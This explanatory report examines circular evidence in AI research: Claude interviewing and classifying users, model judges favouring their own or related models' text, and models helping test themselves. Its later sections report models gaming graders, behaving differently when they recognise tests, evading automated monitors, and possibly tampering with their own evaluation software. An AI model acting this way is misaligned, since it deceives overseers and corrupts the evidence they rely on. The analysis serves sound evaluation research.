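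Near the end, Claude asks whether there is anything else to add, and the participant describes a chatbot that made him feel worse during a period of stress. This is arguably his most serious concern, but the classifier may have missed it because the published shares of concerns come from answers to the earlier question. Claude's opening message also asked him not to share private health details, which may have led other people to leave out hopes or harms involving their health.

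People may also speak differently when the interviewer is the product they are being asked about. Some may soften their criticism out of politeness, while others may be more candid with a machine than with a person. Anthropic also says that Claude might draw on a participant's earlier conversations during the interview if they had turned on the Memory feature. To measure these effects, Anthropic could randomly assign some participants to a human interviewer and others to a written form with the same questions.

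Claude's choice of quotations doesn't change the percentages, but it affects what readers remember. A "representative" quotation could be a typical, clear or moving one, and readers cannot tell which kind Claude favoured. Anthropic also removed the names of other companies' AI products, so the only product readers will see credited with a success or blamed for a failure is Claude. Randomly selected quotations from each category would be duller but would show readers more accurately what it contains.

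The choice of participants and the order of the questions probably make the results too positive, whereas Claude's habit of naming minor problems could inflate the concerns. The study can serve as non-circular evidence of what participants hope to do with their free time, but it is circular as evidence of whether Claude has helped them, because Claude interviewed them, sorted their answers and chose which ones to quote.

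### Linked hopes and fears

Anthropic's most interesting claim is that hopes and fears are connected within the same person. It examined five pairs, each consisting of a benefit and a related harm, and found that people who mentioned the benefit were more likely to mention the harm. It measured the connection as a ratio. If a share *b* of people mention the benefit and a share *h* mention the harm, then

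ratio = (share who mention both) / (*b* × *h*),

which equals 1 if the two are unrelated. For example, 16% of people mentioned emotional support, 12% mentioned emotional dependence, and 22% mentioned at least one of them. About 6% must therefore have mentioned both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two were unrelated, only 1.9% would have done so, which gives a ratio of about 3. Across the five pairs, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.0.

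Anthropic acknowledges that its interview could have produced such links, because it asked first for a vision and then for concerns that would run counter to that vision. But Anthropic argues that if the interview's structure were responsible, the links would be roughly equal in all five pairs and in all groups of people.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the ratio depends on how common the two subjects are. If half of all people mention a benefit, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if everyone who mentions the harm also mentions the benefit. A fairer comparison uses the correlation *r* between the two yes-or-no labels, which is related to the ratio by

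ratio = 1 + *r* √[(1 − *b*)(1 − *h*) / (*bh*)].

Suppose the interview's structure produced exactly the same correlation, 0.25, in every pair.

| Benefit | Harm | Ratio if *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning (33%) | Cognitive atrophy (17%) | 1.8 |
| Better decisions (22%) | Unreliability (37%) | 1.6 |
| Emotional support (16%) | Emotional dependence (12%) | 2.6 |
| Saving time (50%) | Illusory productivity (18%) | 1.5 |
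| Economic empowerment (28%) | Economic displacement (18%) | 1.9 |

A uniform effect would therefore produce ratios from 1.5 to 2.6, which covers most of the range that Anthropic found. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the report gives a correlation of 0.16 for the economic pair, compared with an average of 0.25.

However, question order need not affect all answers equally. Claude asked what would be contrary to the person's own vision, and some visions have a more obvious opposite than others. Someone who has just described AI as a source of comfort is likely to think of becoming dependent on it, while someone who has just described starting a business with AI may not think of losing a job. Question order alone could therefore produce the pattern Anthropic found, with a strong link for emotional support and a weak one for economic empowerment. Asking a random half of the participants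 about their concerns first, without mentioning their vision, would have tested this directly.

Anthropic also points out that participants who valued emotional support from AI worried more about what would happen if they got it than about being denied it, even though enthusiasts might have been expected to defend the use they wanted. This is reasonable evidence that participants were not just promoting AI, but they might not have raised the worry if they hadn't been asked for something contrary to their vision.

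Neither argument deals with the other biases. Committed users may have had more chances to experience both the benefit and the harm than the people who didn't take part. Claude's follow-up questions may have drawn out the connection, and the classifiers could have created some of it. Suppose 16% of people value emotional support, and 10% fear dependence whether or not they value support. If the classifier wrongly finds a fear of dependence in 20% of the people who value support but don't fear dependence, and makes no other errors, the measured ratio is about 2.2, although the true ratio is 1.

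The same pattern could appear because talkative people mention more of everything. Calculating the ratio for mismatched pairs, such as learning and emotional dependence, would help check this. If those ratios are nearly as high, the link comes partly from how much people said. The main report doesn't include these ratios.

The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* exaggerates the result. It says that people who valued AI for learning were three times more likely to worry about cognitive atrophy, but the main report gives the threefold figure only for emotional support. By the report's measure, the ratio for learning could be 3 only if almost everyone who worried about atrophy had mentioned learning as a benefit.

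### Reading more into the same interviews

A month later, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the interviews to study work. Claude inferred participants' occupation, career stage, productivity gains and fear of losing their job, although the interview had no direct questions about many of these. It could infer career stage for about half of participants, and 42% gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive.

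People in occupations where Claude already does more of the tasks were more likely to see a threat to their own job. For each 10-point rise in the share of tasks, the proportion who saw a threat rose by 1.3 points. This finding is stronger than the link between job concerns and attitudes, because the share of tasks came from separate records of how people use Claude. It could still be biased, because Claude may be quicker to interpret a vague remark as fear of job loss if it knows that the speaker is a programmer.

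The same analysis found that, except among people whom AI had slowed down, those who reported larger gains in speed were more worried about their jobs. Claude inferred both the gain and the worry from the same conversation, so this result is more vulnerable to errors that affect both measures. Anthropic concedes that the inferences could be wrong and says that surveys should ask about these subjects directly.

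### A survey of the general public

Anthropic was running such a survey at about the same time, though not to check the interviews. Anthropic (2026) reports that the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. Respondents chose from fixed lists, so no model had to interpret their answers.

Three concerns appear in both studies in similar terms.

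| Concern | American public, from a list | Claude users, in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% | 22.3% |
| Cognitive dependency or atrophy | 56% | 16.3% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 13.6% |

Both studies rank the concerns in the same order, which modestly supports the interview study because the survey used neither its classifiers nor its interviewer. The levels of concern differ greatly, but the studies measured them differently. The survey counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about an item on its list, while the interview study counted only people who raised the concern themselves. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Claude users are a third as worried as the public.

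The survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from who took part. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, ten points below the public as a whole. In the interviews, 24.6% of North Americans raised jobs and the economy. Most of the remaining gap of about 30 points probably comes from differences in how people were asked. Some of it may be because people who volunteer for an interview with Claude are more enthusiastic than other frequent users.

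The hopes are harder to compare. In the survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes from a list of 17, whereas only 9.4% of interviewees had any kind of societal transformation as their main hope. But Claude had asked interviewees what AI could do for them personally, and the classifier recorded only one main hope for each. Someone who wanted both help with email and a cure for cancer could reasonably give a different answer in each study.

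In the survey, people who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who never used AI (54% and 70%), whereas in the interviews, greater exposure was associated with more worry. Both can be true, because the interviews compared occupations among people who all used Claude, and the survey compared users with non-users.

### Whether a model can interpret at all

Some researchers object to the whole approach, however accurate the labels are. Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and other qualitative researchers argued in 2025 that interpretation is a researcher's own work, shaped by their background and position. In reflexive thematic analysis, the method Braun and Clarke are known for, a researcher develops themes through repeated reading, rather than finding them already in the text, and explains how their background and position affected the result. Two researchers may reach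 different themes without either being wrong, so agreement between coders doesn't show that an analysis is good. On this view, a more accurate model would not help, because a model has no position of its own to examine. Having a person approve the themes afterwards doesn't help much either, because that person hasn't done the reading needed to form an interpretation.

For example, in Anthropic's own summary of the hopes, about a third of people (34%) wanted to make room for life, which combines life management, time freedom and financial independence. About a quarter (28%) wanted better work, which combines professional excellence and entrepreneurship. Another researcher could put financial independence in the second group, because it is about money. Then 37% would want success in work and business, and only 25% would want room for life. Both groupings use the same labels, so checking the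 labels against human coders could not show which grouping is right. The Next Web went further than Anthropic and concluded that people most wanted time. Reflexive researchers are right that a classifier cannot make and defend such choices for them.

The objection is much weaker when researchers are counting how many people mentioned losing their jobs. Careful readers will mostly agree about that, and a model's count can be right or wrong. Many studies of open text involve both counting and interpretation, and problems arise when a report presents an interpretation with the precision of a count.

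One person would need more than 13,000 hours to read all 80,508 interviews at ten minutes each, and few teams can read 70 languages. But researchers can find the main themes by reading a random sample. A sample of 200 interviews takes about 33 hours to read and has an 87% chance of including at least one person with a concern that only 1% of people share. A concern shared by 3% will almost certainly appear. The other 80,000 interviews add precise counts, comparisons between countries, and very rare themes.

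A team could therefore read 200 interviews itself, develop its own themes, and then have a model count the ones that are clear enough to count. Reflexive researchers may still object to the counting, but the interpretation would be the team's own. The team could also run a clustering tool on the same interviews and compare the results, but it has to finish its own analysis first so that the tool's output doesn't influence it. The tool may have missed a theme that only the team found, or merged it with another. If only the tool found a theme, the team can read the interviews behind it to check whether they overlooked the theme or the interviews don't support it.

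## Models judging text written by models

When a model sorts interviews, it interprets what people said. In tests of AI systems, models often write the text too, and a model judge scores it. If judges favour their own text or that of related models, the ranking of the systems depends partly on which model is the judge.

### Why winning its own contest proves little

Suppose model X and a rival answer the same 100 questions, and X judges which answer in each pair is better. It picks its own 70 times, which could be because it favours its own writing or because its answers are better. Experts who don't know which model wrote each answer prefer X's 60 times, so X picks its own answers 10 percentage points more often than the independent experts do.

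The excess combines two kinds of mistake. Let *w* be the share of pairs that X deserves to win, *u* the share of its deserved losses that it awards to itself, and *v* the share of its deserved wins that it gives away. Then

excess = (1 − *w*)*u* − *wv*.

Suppose X judges 100 pairs that each include one of its own texts, and its text should win 60 of them. If X wrongly picks its own text in 16 of the other 40 pairs and wrongly rejects it in 6 of the 60, it wins 70 pairs, an excess of 10 percentage points. The two kinds of mistake can cancel out, so researchers often look only at the undeserved wins, which here are 40% of the pairs X should have lost.

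A model can write better answers than people do and still overrate them. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback that OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants gave on students' descriptions of computer code. On average, human experts rated o1's feedback above the teaching assistants', but o1 rated its own feedback higher than the experts did. Such a gap counts as self-preference only if it is larger than the gap between the model's and the experts' ratings of other people's work, because a lenient judge would overrate everyone.

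A judge can vote for its own worse answer without favoring its own text. X gave the worse answer to those 40 questions, so they are probably hard for it, and a judge that cannot tell which answer is right will choose its own half the time by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a control for this, which replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and asks the judge again. If X votes for its own losing answer on 16 of the 40 questions (40%) and for the other model's on 14 (35%), only the difference of 5 percentage points is specific to X's own text.

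### How much survives the control

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to favour them, and that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment and three later ones with an added control, using 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

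On the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries more than two-thirds of the time. This is weaker evidence against self-preference than it seems, because GPT-5 had labelled which summaries were inferior. When the inferior summary was another model's, GPT-4 disagreed with GPT-5's label more often than chance would predict, so the two models probably used different standards for a good summary.

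The models behind the average also differed widely. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own answer in 65% of the comparisons it should have lost, and 23 of those 65 percentage points remained after the control. For Qwen2.5 72B, the rate was 62%, and 19 points remained. These estimates rest on fewer than 60 questions each, but across the experiments, more of the effect tended to remain for larger models. All the judges are now old, so the 89.6% figure may not apply to current ones.

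### Changing the judge instead of the answer

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a different method. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven. Because all eight models rank the same answer, this comparison controls for its quality.

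Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The average places in the table are derived from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Comparisons it awarded itself | Average place it gave its answers | Average place others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
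| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Win rate alone is a misleading measure of a model's bias toward its own answers. Opus 5 has the highest win rate of the eight, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, and the difference between its judgments and theirs is a third of Sol's. The Qwen models' win rates suggest little bias, although they too ranked their own answers higher than any other judge did. Raw scores can also mislead. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them near the top, presumably because it gives all answers low scores.

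This method does not fully control for careless judging. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give each an average place of 4.5, so a careless judge moves weak answers up and strong ones down. That could explain some of the small differences for the Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest. It cannot explain the difference for Sol, because the other judges already placed Sol's answers close to the middle.

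A model may also apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. If those standards favor medical answers that list rare complications, it will write such answers and rank them highly, and they might be better answers. Only physicians can settle whether they are, and Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review. The ranking of models still depends on which judge is used, whichever judge has the better standards.

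The study's 13,760 judgements also cover simulated consultations with patients. In these, models ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, and this gap showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

### Preference for relatives

A judge can favour text from its own model family even when it didn't write any of that text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with older open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge compared its own answers.

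The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading here, because Qwen had the best answers and Yi the worst. On that comparison, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, since it gave the other families 46.0% on average, and the Yi judge looks fair, since it gave them 50.1%.

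Across the four families, this naive comparison within one judge's votes correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, so it mostly measured quality. The corrected preference averaged 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Two people with graduate training in language processing also compared some of the answers without knowing their source. Adjusting for their verdicts did not reduce the preference. However, the two agreed on only 66.5% of pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

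Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie. This keeps a tendency to choose the first answer from being mistaken for family preference, but it also hides any real preference in those pairs, so the 6.7 points may be too low.

Ansari and colleagues found a similar family effect of 1.27 places, but they included each model's rankings of its own answers, so their figure does not separate a preference for other models in the same family from a preference for the model's own answers.

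### Familiar wording and explicit labels

Judges may favour text that is easy for them to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and judges in the family study gave about twice the probability per piece to text from their own family as to other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference, because another factor, such as a shared standard of good writing, could make text both more predictable and more highly rated.

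If self-preference depends on wording, it should shrink when models judge selections of text they didn't write. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 of 200 ready-made, one-sentence story elements, then rate their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. A more flexible analysis of all ten judges also found no significant preference on average, though individual judges varied a lot.

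Chae and colleagues think this result counts against familiarity as an explanation. A simple program correctly identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so each judge's own selections should have been familiar to it. But a tendency to pick certain sentences is a much weaker signal than paragraphs of a model's own prose. The result is still compatible with judges that respond to familiar wording, because the selections contained none.

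The same ten judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. In a second test, which used research proposals rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

In the medical study, showing the judges the name of the model behind each answer had the opposite effect, reducing self-preference from 1.24 places to 1.15. A list of eight model names does not identify which one is the judge, and a model may not reliably know its own name, whereas the phrase "your own selection" in the other experiment is unambiguous. A model's reputation could also raise or lower the rank of its answers once the judge sees its name.

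### Why nine judges can be worth two

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces their individual mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Suppose *n* judges each make errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is

*σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

With independent judges it would be *σ*²/*n*. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

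effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Five judges with a correlation *r* of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Each additional judge helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to just under two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how correlated the errors were in a panel of nine models that labeled about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Three judges with a correlation of 0.1 would provide 2.5 effective votes, so finding judges that make different mistakes is far more useful than adding similar ones.

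All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these mistakes came from using the label "contradiction" too often. Some of the others may be errors in the reference labels, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Difficult items also mislead people, so a human panel would have correlated errors too, but the study's figures don't show whether the correlation would be lower.

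The formula covers only random error, not a bias that all the judges share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.3 places higher, even after adjusting for which model had written it. If the extra length adds nothing useful, a panel of such judges will favor padded answers no matter how many judges it has.

### A search system graded by its own ranker

Dietz and colleagues' search experiment shows how a judge can fail after passing a careful test. Umbrela both re-sorted the search results and scored them. On the 60 best original systems, Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in only 8% of pairs. Researchers usually report this agreement as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here, tau was 0.84.

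Dietz and colleagues then sorted each system's documents by the grades Umbrela had given them. Search researchers commonly score ranked lists with NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. A simple version divides each document's grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for the best possible order.

Suppose Umbrela grades two documents 3 and 1, while a human assessor grades them 1 and 3. A list sorted by Umbrela's grades puts the first document on top. By those grades, the list's total is 3/1 + 1/1.58, or 3.63, which is the best possible, so the list scores 1. By the human grades, the total is 1/1 + 3/1.58, or 2.89, so the list scores 2.89/3.63, or 0.80. When Umbrela's grades are also used to score the list, the order is always perfect, and the list can lose points only for good documents that the system failed to find.

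The human assessors confirmed that re-sorting improved the results, but they did not confirm that Umbrela could still identify the best systems. Tau fell to 0.63 for all 60 systems and to 0.44 for the top 20, where Umbrela and the assessors disagreed on the order of about 28% of pairs. The lower agreement among the top systems matters because new research usually has to beat them.

Circularity may not explain the whole fall in tau. Re-sorting every system's results with the same tool makes the systems more alike, so even an unrelated judge would find them harder to rank. Scoring the re-sorted lists with an unrelated model would show how much of the fall comes from this similarity. The experiment was also an extreme case because it used identical grades for sorting and scoring. But one of the original systems, which already contained a model-based evaluator, scored 0.81 with Umbrela and only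 0.63 with human assessors, so the problem isn't confined to simulations.

The original tau of 0.84 came mostly from systems that did not use such evaluators. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a good validation result becomes less reliable once developers act on it. When they see that a judge agrees with people, they build it into their systems, where it brings real improvements. The systems that the judge then has to score no longer resemble those on which researchers validated it. The best of them also meet all of the judge's criteria, so its scores can no longer separate them, even if people can.

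That paper presents no new data, but its argument predicts the fall in tau. Dietz also claims that developers can make most safeguards, such as panels of judges and varied prompts, useless for evaluation by building them into their own systems. This is convincing for a published judge. A judge that organisers keep secret would be harder to copy, and Dietz and colleagues recommend concealing the evaluator's identity and prompt. Secrecy gives less protection if the hidden judge makes the same errors as the public ones. Dietz mainly recommends collecting new human judgements on current systems in every round of evaluation.

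The design company Canva used a language model to write test cases for evaluating its search system. For each case, the model wrote a document, some similar documents, and a query from an imaginary user trying to find the first document again. The right answer was known from the start, so neither a person nor a model had to judge relevance. Canva's search system contained no language model, and the company tested promising changes on real users afterwards. This method works for finding a particular document, but not for questions to which many documents might be relevant.

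### What the remedies achieve

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Hiding model names | None: self-preference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown |
| Not telling judges which text is their own | Avoids a shift of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale |
| Giving judges a rubric | No clear effect: 1.22 places with a rubric, 1.26 without |
| Asking for reasoning before the verdict | Inconsistent, with more self-preference in some Qwen models |
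| Using judges from other families | Avoids an average family preference of 6.7 points |
| Human checks on disputed items | Not measured in these studies |

Hiding names is still sensible because it has no downside and prevents reputation from influencing the judge. But researchers should not present it as protection against self-preference, because judges favour their own text even without being told whose it is. Rubrics are similarly limited. Ansari and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, in which self-preference persisted even when judges only had to answer yes-or-no questions about objective criteria. Rubrics are still worth keeping because they let people see why an answer received its score.

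Choosing judges from different model families than the candidates has the best support. When one judge in a panel came from the same family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the results differed from those of a balanced panel. Some of that difference is ordinary disagreement between judges, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed 2% to 13% of results.

A panel with one judge from every competing family does not cancel the bias completely, because some families favour their own models more than others do. In a contest between Gemma and Llama, if the Gemma judge gives its own family an extra 8.4 points and the Llama judge gives its own an extra 3.4, a four-judge average would be about 1.3 points too favourable to Gemma. Dietz and colleagues suggest leaving out any judge's vote on a related system. When comparing two families, the organisers should leave out both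 related judges, which would leave a four-family panel with only two judges for each pair. Those two may still share errors with each other and with the systems they are judging.

Having people check only the items on which model judges disagree can leave most of the items to check and still miss errors on which all the judges agree. In the nine-judge panel, all nine were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and wrong on 51, so at most 341 verdicts were unanimous. People would have to check the remaining items, about 660 or more. Even if they made no mistakes, as many as 51 wrong verdicts would remain, or 15% of the unanimous ones. As in literature screening, people would therefore also need to check a random sample of the items on which the judges agreed.

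## When the model being measured helps to measure itself

AI developers test each new model before release, and the tests involve so much code and so many transcripts that developers use their own models for part of the work, sometimes including the model under test. That model could introduce ordinary bugs, overlook the same things as the models it helps to assess, or deliberately influence the results. Different evidence is relevant to each risk.

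### Claude Opus 4.6 repairs its own tests

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure it. It judged that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also concedes that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is developing mitigations. Anthropic doesn't say in the passage how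 many changes the model made or how many of them people reviewed.

People reviewed the conclusions about dangerous capabilities. One group of teams wrote a report, another team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision. These reviewers could catch a bad argument, but some of the results they reviewed came from software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair.

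Critics replied that Anthropic's second reason is circular, because the evidence that the model is safe comes from evaluations the model worked on. They are right, but the loop weakens the evidence without necessarily destroying it. Let *q* be the probability, before testing, that the model has dangerous goals, *d* the chance that sound tests would reveal them, and *c* the chance that a model with such goals would also have spoiled those tests. If the tests never raise false alarms, the probability of dangerous goals after a clean result is

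*q*[1 − *d*(1 − *c*)] / (*q*[1 − *d*(1 − *c*)] + 1 − *q*).

Suppose *q* is 1% and *d* is 80%. If the model could not have spoiled the tests, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.2%. If *c* is 50%, the probability falls only to 0.6%, and if *c* is 100%, it stays at 1%. Then Anthropic would be relying entirely on its first reason, its confidence in its training methods. That confidence presumably comes in part from similar tests of earlier Claude models, although it doesn't come from Opus 4.6's own tests.

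### Bugs that nobody intended

Ordinary mistakes in test software can change a result considerably. The Opus 4.6 card gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with the first harness, so its lead was about eight points or less than one, depending on which GPT-5.2-Codex score is used.

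People write bugs too, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified showed, and a capable model may remove more bugs than it adds. But a team short of time will mostly investigate results that look wrong. Correcting only the tests a model failed, as in the SWE-bench audit, can raise its score but not lower it.

This bias is cautious in a test of dangerous capabilities, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. But the same habit makes the model look safer in a test of behaviour. If staff examine only the transcripts marked as misbehaviour, they clear the false alarms but don't count any misbehaviour that the test missed.

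Some scores in the card came from organisations that ran the tests themselves, so bugs in Anthropic's software could not have affected them. The ARC Prize Foundation measured a score of 69.17% on its private set of ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, and Vals AI measured 60.7% on a test of financial research. Anthropic could check its own evaluations by rerunning a sample of them with software that Opus 4.6 had never edited. Matching results would be evidence against both bugs and deliberate interference in the parts the model had edited.

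The decision on whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research depended less on software. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that the model, with current or near-future tools, could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

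Asking people avoids having the model assess itself, but 16 people are very few. Even if they were chosen at random, a unanimous answer would be compatible with about 17% of staff disagreeing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Opus 4.6, says that earlier research found it difficult to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. It adds that Anthropic's argument misses that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

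### Claude models assess Claude Opus 4.8

Later system cards describe evaluations in which models read and score far more material than staff could. In an automated audit, an investigator model talks to the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic ran about 2,600 of these investigations for Claude Opus 4.8. Other Claude models did much of the work described in that model's card.

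| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Investigating Opus 4.8's behaviour in conversation | Mythos Preview, and a version of Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training |
| Summarising transcripts from Opus 4.8's training, to find worrying behaviour | Opus 4.7 |
| Scoring how well Opus 4.8 follows the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have | Opus 4.7 |
| Reviewing a nearly final draft of the card | Mythos Preview |

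Opus 4.8 did not mark its own work in any of these tasks, but models from one family may share blind spots. Critics of the card argue that agreement between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may show only that the two models have the same assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases.

A related model can still be a useful reviewer. Mythos Preview, which had access to internal discussions of the assessment, found the draft mostly accurate. But it recommended that Anthropic admit that no evaluation tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well in training for strategic reasons. Still, nobody can tell from such a review what the reviewer missed.

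People can find out by reading randomly chosen transcripts. Suppose 1% of the 2,600 investigations, or 26, contain a kind of misbehaviour that the judge model doesn't recognise. Staff who read only the transcripts with bad scores might never see it, but if they read 300 chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, provided they recognised it themselves.

Other developers also use automated tools to check the instruments that measure models, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can check a flaw in a public benchmark more easily than a judgement about private transcripts, because they can inspect the task.

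### What a self-preference test can rule out

Anthropic tested whether its judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and treats the result as evidence that self-preference did not greatly influence the scores. The test is worth running because Chae and colleagues found that labels can change a judge's scores.

But it measures only the effect of the label. Suppose a judge gives Claude's answers an average score of 8 and a rival's 7, whichever name is attached, while people give both 7. The label has no effect, but the judge still favours Claude by a point. A judge can also miss errors without favouring anyone, for example if it fails to detect a mistake that it would make itself.

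To test for shared blind spots, researchers need blind human labels for transcripts from Claude and from other developers' models, so they can compare the judge's recall on both sets. A judge from another developer would be cheaper than human labelers, but it may share some of those blind spots.

Anthropic also used an instrument that examines the numerical activity inside the model instead of the text it writes. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote in its reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In about 5% of sampled episodes, its internal activity showed signs that it was aware of being graded, and in about 0.5% it showed signs that the model was exploiting that awareness.

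The 0.5% and the 0.1% are not directly comparable. The 0.5% includes some cases that Anthropic considers benign, and it may leave out others because Anthropic examined only part of each transcript. The method of decoding the internal activity could also be wrong, but it should err for different reasons than a judge that reads text. If the model's reasoning about graders doesn't appear in the text, replacing a Claude judge with one from another model family won't reveal it.

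### Deliberate influence

The findings about graders also weaken Anthropic's case for accepting the risk with Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. But a model with no lasting goal can still distort a measurement by trying to please the grader in its current task. Opus 4.8 showed signs of this in a small share of its training episodes.

That is still far from tampering with evaluation software, and Anthropic reports no such tampering in its passage on Opus 4.6. That absence is only modestly reassuring, because the same system card reports that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing.

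A model could also influence its assessment by behaving differently when it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell evaluations from real use, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the model became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and to deceive people unprompted. This may mean it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. However, suppressing a meaningless pattern sometimes reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as suppressing the real one did, so the interference itself may have caused the change in behaviour.

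An outside evaluator doesn't solve this problem, since the model can recognise an outsider's test too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not reach a firm conclusion about Opus 4.6 for this reason. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary use are better evidence here, but people or models still have to read them.

### An index of Claude's work, rated by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that would let the public track how much AI contributes to building its own successors. The best known is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI.

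| Level | Role of AI in a task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Does large portions under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of the task from a general instruction, with a person supervising |
| AL5 | Does everything without a person |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. These figures come from an index that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of activity each week in July 2026 and used a Claude-based agent to catalogue 15,000 tasks.

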